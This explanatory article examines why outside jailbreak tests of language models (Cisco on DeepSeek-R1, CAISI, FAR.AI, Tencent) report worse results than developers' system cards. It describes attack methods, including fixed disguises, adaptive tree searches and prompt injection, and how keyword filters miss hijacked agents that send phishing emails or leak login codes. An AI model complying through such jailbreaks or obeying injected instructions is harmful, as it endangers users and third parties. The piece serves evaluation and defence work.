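# When outside safety tests contradict AI developers' reported safety figures

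## What developers report and what outside testers measure

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and publish figures on how well this works. Outside researchers, security firms, government institutes and journalists also test the same models, and since January 2025 they have often measured far worse results. Somebody may have made a mistake, or two careful teams may have measured different things under similar names. Readers need to know how each side got its number to tell which happened.

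### What a system card contains

Developers publish most of their figures in system cards, also called model cards, which describe a model's tests, safety results and safeguards and usually come out at launch. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model released with more safeguards (Fable 5) and with fewer (Mythos 5). It runs to more than 300 pages, with chapters on weapons and cyberattack risks, harmful requests, the hijacking of AI agents, the model's own conduct and its general abilities. Three kinds of safety figure recur in such cards, and this one contains all three.

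The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The share it complies with is the compliance rate, which xAI, the developer of Grok, has also called the answer rate. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with undisguised harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It judged 96.94% of the replies harmless through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and 98.51% on claude.ai, the consumer site. "Harmless" is slightly broader than "refused" because it includes replies that steer the user somewhere safe. A model could score 100% by refusing everything, so Anthropic also reports the share of acceptable requests that Fable 5 turned down, which was 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai.

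Developers also report how well their models resist known jailbreaks. A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards were meant to block, such as a request for malware presented as fiction. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests that its policies disallow and graded the replies by its usual method. It had first removed the examples that all its models, including older ones, handled safely. On a different set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside partner of Anthropic tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful cyber requests.

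Such numbers depend heavily on which jailbreaks are tested. Old ones that every developer has already patched make a model look safer than it is, while a set built to be difficult makes it look less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores on deliberately adversarial prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

The figure that sounds most impressive is how much effort experts spent attacking a model without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models, offered rewards for breaking the safeguards on cyber tasks. By June 5, 2026, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but contestants had found two jailbreaks that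 each worked on a particular task. They were attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and had no API access to automate their work. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked Fable 5's own safeguards and needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. Anthropic published both findings in the same chapter. They are consistent, because a jailbreak can work well without being universal.

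Anthropic and outside testers define a broad jailbreak differently. Anthropic defines it as a technique that unblocks "most or all" cyber tasks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the requests in a domain, so a technique that works on 60 out of 100 chemical-weapons requests does not count. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic said instead that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top band of a severity scale that Anthropic had drafted in the meantime. The scale gives points for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique as well as for how many tasks the technique unlocks, so a broad jailbreak that its finder keeps secret might not reach the top band.

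### One test from start to finish

All of these figures come from the same procedure. The tester chooses requests and a configuration, sends attacks, judges the responses and calculates a rate. For example, Franco (2026), who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Claude models and described each step in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*.

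Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to child safety, and 55 subcategories. Each subcategory holds between 28 and 599 requests, so the larger ones count for more in the overall rate. Timm and colleagues covered only weapons and cyberattacks, with 360 requests. Outside specialists reviewed half of them, and the team reworked any that a user could make seem harmless by leaving out the motive. A model might do well on one list and badly on the other even if both lists are sound.

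Some lists of test requests are faulty. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine. Small lists also give imprecise rates. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculated that if 75 of 150 requests get through, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. They cite published evaluations with as few as 40 requests.

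The configuration is everything around the model during the test: access route, system prompt, filters, reasoning setting (how much the model works through before it answers) and version. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer or a business deploying the model places before the user's messages, such as a bank's instruction to discuss only banking. A safety classifier, or filter, is a separate automated check that blocks harmful requests or outputs. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request to write ransomware, for example, the older Opus 4.8 handles the request instead on most interfaces.

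Franco queried all three models as black boxes through an API. Another tester might just as reasonably have used the consumer site, and this choice can outweigh every other difference between tests. In Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout 58% of conversations through the API with no system prompt, and 96% on claude.ai with one. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters that customers get, so its published rates look worse than the product's would. It has also trained Astra to be stricter with users it has flagged as high-risk, so two testers with different account histories may be testing slightly different behavior.

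Minor technical choices in a test's setup can change its results. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on a small open model from Meta, varying only the setup in ways that a competent researcher might. The attack succeeded on 85% of requests with one software library's default prompt format, on 71% with a compressed copy of the model and on 47% when the team left out the system message.

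A static attack uses a fixed set of prompts, such as the same thousand disguised requests sent to every model in a comparison. In an adaptive attack, the attacker, often another AI model, reads each refusal, rewrites the request and tries again. Franco used both kinds. One family of attacks put every request through six fixed disguises, and another reworded each request once to sound persuasive. In two more families, an uncensored open model revised the request over several rounds, either by rewriting it repeatedly or by developing a branching tree of versions.

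Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search against a live model for each of their many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that static attacks tend to fail against the most robust models, so finding no successful attacks in their test is weaker evidence that a model would resist a patient attacker. Results also depend on the attacker's ability. Franco switched to a newer attacker model for the last of the three targets and cautions that the comparison is therefore between attacker-target pairs.

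Testers also choose the length of the exchange. A single-turn test has one prompt and one reply, while a multi-turn test covers a whole conversation. Fable 5's 58% rate on suicide and self-harm came from multi-turn tests. Its rate on single messages about the same subject was 99.34% through the API.

Next, a judge (or grader) decides which responses count as harmful. The judge may be a person with written criteria or a model that receives the request and the reply. Franco used a fast automated scorer to pick out candidates, then had five models, each from a different company, judge them, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. Timm and colleagues required a reply to pass three automated checks: it had to comply, address the request, and contain at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. Both kinds of judge make errors, which can change the measured rate substantially.

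People can also disagree on principle about what the same evidence shows. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that they said showed a jailbreak of Fable 5, along with the model's alleged system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Anthropic does not consider an exposed system prompt a cybersecurity risk, and it concedes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

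The last step is to divide the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts, which gives the attack success rate (ASR). Franco's counts for Opus 4.8 show how much the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The branching search succeeded on 667 of 7,826 requests, or 8.5%, and each search counted as one attempt however many prompts it used. With the fixed disguises, every request counted as six attempts, so 80 successes in 46,956 attempts gave a rate of 0.17%. If Franco had divided by requests instead, and each of the 80 successes had been on a different request, the rate would have been 1.0%. Pooling all four families of attack gives 2.0%. All of these rates are correct, and any of them could be reported as the rate at which attacks succeed against Opus 4.8.

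### What repeated attempts do to a rate

When a tester counts by request, the result depends on the number of tries per request. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Tries per request | Chance of at least one success if p = 1% | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.1% |
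|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A developer who reports a 1% success rate and an outside tester who reports 63% could be describing identical behaviour, if the developer counts single tries and the tester counts any success in 100 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study had given its own method 392 tries at each request and kept the best result, but had scored the rival on a single output per request. Repetition alone can produce a high score. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high, and got at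 least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate after repeated tries. If one of 100 requests always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1% on a single try and still 1% after 100 tries at each request, but the formula predicts 63%. It underestimates the success of an adaptive attacker, who learns from each refusal and so has better odds on later tries. The formula is good for checking whether two figures could be compatible, but it is a poor way to predict what an attacker will achieve.

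Some developers now report how many attempts an attacker was allowed. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all n attempts, and plots the result as n grows. For Astra, it also reports a Gray Swan figure for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. The attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% on a single attempt, so reporting the single-attempt rate would have given a much smaller number.

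### Three kinds of contradiction

When an outside result looks worse than the developer's, the disagreement can take one of three forms.

Two measurements conflict when they measure the same quantity and get different results. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 97% of a public list of requests sent through the API. An outside tester sends the same list to the same version through the API, applies the same criteria, and gets 80%. Either someone has made an error or the model served under that name has changed, and the two sides could settle the matter by exchanging logs. The two tests must match at all five steps to produce such a clear conflict, so different headline figures are not enough to establish one.

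A reported figure is undercut when it is accurate but a measurement of something else shows that it doesn't mean what readers thought. For example, a model might refuse 97% of direct requests, while an outside tester with a reusable jailbreak gets help on most of them within an hour. Both measurements are correct, so the dispute is about whether the developer presented a narrow result as evidence of broader safety. That depends on how the developer described the figure and what else it disclosed. Anthropic's contest result does fairly well by this standard, because the British finding and the limits on the contestants appear beside it.

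An unreported failure occurs when an outside tester finds that safeguards fail for a harm, language or product feature on which the developer has published no figure. The developer has at most given a general assurance, so the finding does not contradict a specific number. It matters whether the developer tested for the failure and withheld the result or never tested for it, but outsiders can seldom find out which.

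A case's category can change as details emerge. Two different refusal rates for one model look like conflicting measurements at first, but the case belongs with the undercut figures if only one team tested with the system prompt on.

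## DeepSeek-R1 and the Cisco test of January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, reportedly at a small fraction of the usual training cost, and anyone could download it. On January 31, nine days after the date on DeepSeek's launch paper, Cisco, a networking company that also sells security software, announced the results of a test it had run with the University of Pennsylvania. The testers had jailbroken R1 on all 50 harmful requests they tried. This was a failure DeepSeek hadn't reported, rather than one that contradicted its figures, because it had published no jailbreak figure. But the launch paper had given readers some reason to think that R1 was safe.

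### What DeepSeek published at launch

DeepSeek's launch paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), covers harmlessness in a short passage about the last stage of training, which used reinforcement learning. This method trains a model to produce answers that score higher. DeepSeek scored answers to math and coding problems with fixed rules, and answers to general requests with reward models, which predict what people would prefer. It judged helpfulness only on the summary that follows the reasoning, but harmlessness on the whole response. This is sensible because R1 shows users its reasoning, and a dangerous detail is as useful there as in the final answer.

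DeepSeek then tested R1 on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, writing, programming and mathematics. None of them measured how R1 handles harmful requests, and DeepSeek reported neither a refusal rate nor a jailbreak test. The only effect of safety training that it quantified was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where R1 scored 63.7% and the company's earlier model V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to R1's tendency to refuse certain queries after "safety RL" and estimated that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70%. It did not identify the queries. A reader could reasonably have concluded that R1 had working safeguards, perhaps even overcautious ones. DeepSeek's list of planned improvements included software engineering and the mixing of languages, but not safety.

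DeepSeek also released six smaller distilled models, which it made by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models, so they never went through the harmlessness stage.

### How Cisco ran the test

The requests came from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with 400 harmful text requests in seven categories and a standard procedure for scoring attacks. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work and wanted results that researchers could compare. Under one common scoring method, changing only the maximum length of the model's reply moved the success rate by up to 30%. The *HarmBench* procedure therefore fixes the reply length and uses a trained classifier to decide whether the reply contains the harmful behavior.

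Cisco took its requests from HarmBench but described a different way of scoring the replies. An automated algorithm attacked each of 50 randomly chosen requests, software checked whether the model had refused, and people verified the jailbreaks. Cisco counted successes by request and did not report how many attempts it allowed for each. That number could be large, because Cisco wrote that its approach went beyond its earlier research on Tree of Attack with Pruning, a method that searches through many versions of a request. The assessment cost less than $50, or less than a dollar per request to R1.

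Some press coverage blurred the difference between the harmful requests and the jailbreaks. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described the 50 items as common jailbreak prompts. HarmBench's entries are undisguised harmful requests, and the algorithm had to find a jailbreak for each one. The 100% therefore doesn't mean that R1 would have answered all 50 if asked directly.

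Cisco set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to zero, so that the model always picked the most likely next word. This makes a run easier to reproduce. DeepSeek had used 0.6 in its own tests because zero made long answers repetitive and scores unstable. The difference seems unlikely to excuse R1's result, though. A jailbreak that works at temperature zero still shows a safety failure, and at a higher temperature an attacker can get several different replies to the same prompt, which gives more chances to succeed.

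Cisco described its sample as a uniform draw from HarmBench, whose size it gave as 400 requests, but reported that the sample covered only six of the seven categories. The harms that Dyos listed match every category except copyright. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 400 requests, and a uniform draw of 50 would miss all of them less than one time in a million, so Cisco probably sampled from a shorter list. Leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text is reasonable in a security test, but it means that the result applies only to the rest of HarmBench.

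Success rates on the same benchmark can vary widely depending on the attack. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested eight other attacks on DeepSeek models much smaller than R1 and scored the responses with HarmBench's own classifier. The attacks succeeded about 17% to 53% of the time on those models, and 12% to 56% of the time on an older version of GPT-4. These results do not refute Cisco's, since both the models and the attacks differ.

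### What 50 requests can and cannot separate

Cisco attacked five other models in the same way and published the comparison as a chart. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave the rates for o1 (26%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (36%). TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reported 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86% for a nonexistent "GPT 1.5 Pro". Fisher (2025), in *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”*, correctly assigned the 86% to OpenAI's GPT-4o. None of these reports gave a rate for the sixth model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* placed it only between 36% and 96%, so the table leaves Gemini out.

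The last column below adds the exact 95% confidence interval for each rate, assuming the 50 requests are a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones.

| Model | Jailbroken requests out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
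| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

The lower limit of R1's interval is the true success rate at which the chance of 50 successes in a row falls to 2.5%. That rate is about 92.9%, since 0.929^50 is about 0.025, so the test is compatible with an attack that fails on one request in 14. The interval is wider for any single kind of harm, because 50 requests in six categories make about eight per category, and eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate as low as 63%.

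The test cannot show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama. If both models faced the same 50 requests, they differed on only two. Even if the models were equally easy to jailbreak, both differences would favor the same model half the time. The evidence of a difference between R1 and GPT-4o is stronger. GPT-4o resisted seven requests where R1 failed, and if the two were equally easy to jailbreak, all seven differences would favor the same model only once in 64 times. The gaps between R1 and both Claude and o1 are far too large to be due to chance, but Claude and o1 scored too close together to rank with confidence.

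Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance." Llama resisted only two requests. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1. It would have been fairer to put the models in two or three groups than to single out R1, the one with the round number. Also, once an attack succeeds almost every time on several models, the success rate no longer distinguishes them, and the number of attempts needed for each jailbreak would be a more informative measure.

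Cisco's post recommended third-party guardrails and mentioned the company's own AI security product. This commercial interest is a reason to read its framing with care, but other testers also found R1 easy to jailbreak. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* reported that the security firm Adversa AI got dangerous instructions from the model. According to SecurityWeek, several security companies found that R1 was vulnerable to old jailbreaks that other developers had already fixed. Capacity Media reported that another firm, Enkrypt AI, found R1 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output, while the ratio in Cisco's test was just under four. The claim that R1 was much weaker than o1 is well supported, but the size of the difference depends on who was testing. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Dyos asked for comment.

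The table's results date from January 2025, and all six models are now old. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested fifteen newer closed models and found that single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time. DeepSeek has since published safety figures of its own and released new models. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's 2026 study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that the model blocked every direct request but that attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

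### Whether cheap training was to blame

As a possible explanation, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient methods, including reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought reasoning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms." It compared R1's reported training cost of about $6 million with the hundreds of millions that leading models usually require.

Cisco's own results fit this badly. The model that resisted best, o1, is also a reasoning model, and OpenAI had pioneered the long chain of thought with it. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o were not reasoning models, and neither came from a developer known for frugality, yet the attack worked on 96% and 86% of requests. Distillation is an especially odd suspect. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for its smaller models, so distillation could have weakened the students but not R1 itself. (Cisco did not specify which size of R1 it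 had tested, though its description is of the full model.)

Even without these cases, Cisco could not have isolated a cause by comparing six models from five companies. R1 differed from o1 in its training data, its budget, its developer's priorities and probably in several other ways. A proper test would vary only the suspected part of the training. Cisco could have come closer to that by attacking V3, because DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, but V3 was not among the six.

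Another commenter on Cisco's post suggested, more modestly, that DeepSeek put little effort into safety, whatever the rest of the training cost. This explanation seems likelier. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used 106,000 labeled safety examples, which is not negligible, but applied rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement-learning stage. That sounds like a late and fairly brief effort, but nobody can tell whether it was unusually brief without the same details from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Llama's result is also a reason not to assume that a richer company's safety training would have held up.

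### The same questions in Chinese and English

Cisco's test was in English, as was most early research on R1's safety. A team at the telecom company China Unicom complained of this in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (February 2025) and found deficiencies in both R1 and V3 with a Chinese-language benchmark. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, March 2025) compared the two models in English and Chinese, which partly provides the comparison that Cisco left out.

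Ying and colleagues wrote 3,100 test questions based on a Chinese government standard for generative AI services. The questions cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and breaches of "core socialist values", a category that takes in terrorism and violence as well as incitement to subvert the state. Some of what counts as a failure here would not count in HarmBench, so the rates are not comparable with Cisco's. These were plain questions with no jailbreak. Two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, judged the replies, and people checked a sample. The study still calls the share of unsafe replies an attack success rate. Averaged over the four categories that the researchers could score, the results were:

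| Model | Unsafe replies in Chinese | Unsafe replies in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 62.2% |

Ying and colleagues report that the models did worse in English than in Chinese by an average of 21.7 percentage points. The gap was 39.8 points for R1 but only 3.6 for V3, and on commercial misconduct V3 did slightly better in English. R1's rate was higher than V3's by 13.2 points in Chinese and 49.3 in English. The average of these two differences is 31.25 points, which matches the figure given with the study's results, but the introduction gives 30.4.

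R1's extra training seems to have made it somewhat less safe on plain questions, mostly in English. Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to R1's visible chain of thought. That could be right, since a model might include harmful details in its reasoning and then give a harmless answer. Scoring the same replies with and without the reasoning would test this, but they report no such comparison.

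The order reversed with jailbreaks, and V3 did worse than R1. The team took 1,000 of its questions, had models such as GPT-4 rewrite them using common jailbreak techniques, and asked safety experts to refine the results. V3 then gave unsafe replies 95% to 100% of the time in many categories, while R1 typically did so 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. This result bears most directly on Cisco's explanation because Cisco also tested jailbreaks. If reinforcement learning and long reasoning had made R1 easy to jailbreak, V3 should have resisted better than R1 did.

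The reversal doesn't rule out cheap training as a cause, because V3 was also cheap to train. Ying and colleagues raise the same suspicion about V3, suggesting that DeepSeek may have neglected safety in its low-cost training method. Their evidence is that V3 did far worse on the jailbreaks than other Chinese models without long reasoning, such as Hunyuan, which gave unsafe replies only 1.9% of the time on average. Hunyuan's result shows that a model could resist these particular jailbreaks, but the study did not compare the models' training costs or how much of that money went into safety.

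## DeepSeek's own safety figures and later outside tests

In September 2025, eight months after R1's launch, the journal *Nature* published a new version of the R1 paper that added a safety report. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives results for R1 with and without a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. R1 did about as well as its American competitors with the filter, but without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of DeepSeek's jailbreak prompts. People who download R1 don't get the filter, so DeepSeek's own tests largely confirm what Cisco found with 50 requests in January.

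### How the filter works

The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* also describes the filter, which DeepSeek calls its risk control system. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in sensitive conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to check them against eleven safety standards, including ones on violence, crime, privacy and risky financial advice. The instructions include a warning that the user may be attempting a jailbreak. If V3 finds a violation, the system can retract the exchange.

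V3 reviews only the conversations that the keyword list has flagged. A harmful exchange gets no review if the user's message contains none of the listed words, so the system depends on how good the list is.

### R1's results with and without the filter

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. For the jailbreak test, it collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with the same questions. GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek tested the other companies' models with whatever filters those companies use.

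| Model | Unsafe replies, direct questions | Unsafe replies, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
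| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The filter removed about 95% of R1's unsafe replies to jailbreaks but only about two thirds of its unsafe replies to direct questions. As a result, the filtered R1 gave unsafe replies less often to jailbreaks than to direct questions. A likely reason is that jailbreak templates are long and conspicuous, and so more likely to contain a listed keyword. The test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, so the 4.3% unsafe rate shows that the filter catches known jailbreaks but is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who keeps revising their prompts.

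The filter also made R1 refuse more often. Refusals of direct questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3%, although DeepSeek itself prefers a safe, informative answer to a refusal. All of these questions were about sensitive subjects, so the result doesn't show how often the filter blocks ordinary requests.

DeepSeek also compared the models on six public safety benchmarks. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models did slightly better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests. That is true of R1 only with the filter, which brought its average score to 95.0%, against 93.6% for o1 and 92.2% for GPT-4o. Without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9%, the lowest of the six models. This matches its jailbreak figure only by coincidence.

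The whole drop comes from HarmBench, the benchmark Cisco had used. R1 scored 89.3% on it with the filter and 35.0% without. DeepSeek gives only one score for each of the other five benchmarks and uses it in both averages. If the filter raised any of those scores, the true average without it is even lower.

DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright, because the model would write out song lyrics on request. This can't be the full explanation. If DeepSeek used all 400 of HarmBench's text requests, a score of 35% means R1 failed on 260 of them. Even if it failed on all 100 copyright requests, it must have failed on at least 160 of the other 300, which is more than half.

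R1's visible reasoning seems to have been a larger factor. When DeepSeek rescored the unfiltered R1 on HarmBench with the chain of thought hidden, its score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. V3 scored 67.0%, so most of the gap between the two models on this benchmark came from what R1 wrote before its final answer. The March 2025 study of R1 in Chinese and English did not include this comparison. On the other benchmarks, hiding the reasoning changed R1's score by about one point at most. In an outside test, the Chinese institute CAICT and the company Ant Group also examined R1's reasoning and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning processes, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

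DeepSeek deserves credit for disclosing the unfavorable numbers, but its summary of them can mislead. It wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behavior. With the filter, 6.6% of R1's replies in that category were unsafe, a lower rate than any other company's model had. Without it, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of all six models.

### What a download leaves out

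An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. R1's filter is software separate from its weights. DeepSeek operates the filter, which uses a keyword list and a second model.

A company that offers R1 to its own customers can build a similar system, and DeepSeek advises developers to do so. DeepSeek published the full instructions it gives V3, which acts as its reviewer, but the company would still need its own keyword list and a reviewer model. V3 is expensive to run because it has 671 billion parameters. A cheaper model might work well enough, but DeepSeek did not test one.

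None of this helps against someone who downloads R1 to misuse it, since they have no reason to install a filter. Including a filter in the download would make little difference, because they could switch it off.

DeepSeek acknowledges that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks for this reason. Yet it wrote that the open version of R1 has "a moderate level of safety standard". It based this on a test in 50 languages, where R1 without the filter scored 74.2% and GPT-4o scored 75.2%. The test used translations of the direct questions, with no jailbreaks, and a refusal earned four points out of five. "Moderate" fairly describes that result, but not a model that gives unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts.

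### The US government's tests

On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1 models. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, but CAISI also tested resistance to jailbreaks and to the hijacking of AI agents.

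R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, under public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

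Ticong also reported that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the others. DeepSeek's models therefore ran without DeepSeek's filter, while the closed American models may have run with theirs. The comparison realistically reflects what a user can get out of each model, but it doesn't separate the effect of safety training from the effect of filters.

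DeepSeek's own tests of R1 gave a result similar to CAISI's. Without its filter, R1 scored 85.9% in DeepSeek's tests, and a later version, also without the filter, scored 94% in CAISI's. The two results agree well, given that the questions and jailbreaks were different and that DeepSeek picked templates at random, whereas CAISI's figure is for one technique. Without DeepSeek's result, a reader might reasonably discount CAISI's, because its announcement was openly political and quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

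CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for prompt injection through the emails, websites and other data that an AI agent processes. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. Ticong reported one underlying result, that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

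DeepSeek's safety report does not cover hijacking, so this failure was unreported. The filter DeepSeek describes would probably not have helped much, because it looks for keywords in the user's message, and in a hijacking that message is harmless.

DeepSeek's newer models may do better. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, in DeepSeek's own software for running agents. The team, from the Chinese company Tencent, made 14,560 attack attempts, of which 5.6% fully succeeded. Attacks that only had to change what the agent wrote succeeded 35.7% of the time, according to a model judge, while those that needed a sensitive action, such as a money transfer, succeeded 2.5% of the time. These rates are averages over 13 methods, many of them weak, but a real attacker would use the strongest, which succeeded about 17%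 of the time. Hidden text in files succeeded 25.5% of the time. CAISI used different attacks and agent software, so the gap between its 37% and Tencent's 2.5% does not measure how much DeepSeek has improved.

CAISI returned to DeepSeek twice in 2026. In an evaluation of V4-Pro published on May 1, CAISI (2026) measured ability and cost but not safeguards. It found that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, although the gap looked more like two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. V4-Pro did worse on some benchmarks that DeepSeek's report left out. To check its own setup, CAISI reran one benchmark from the report and reproduced DeepSeek's score.

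The other evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covered another Chinese company's model and used DeepSeek V4 for comparison. CAISI again ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights and cautioned that tests through the developers' APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

### V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) described the architecture, license and training data but gave no refusal rate or jailbreak result. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has sections on standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none on safety evaluation. DeepSeek had published a detailed safety test of R1 later on, including unflattering results, but for V4 it published about as little on safety as it had at R1's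 launch.

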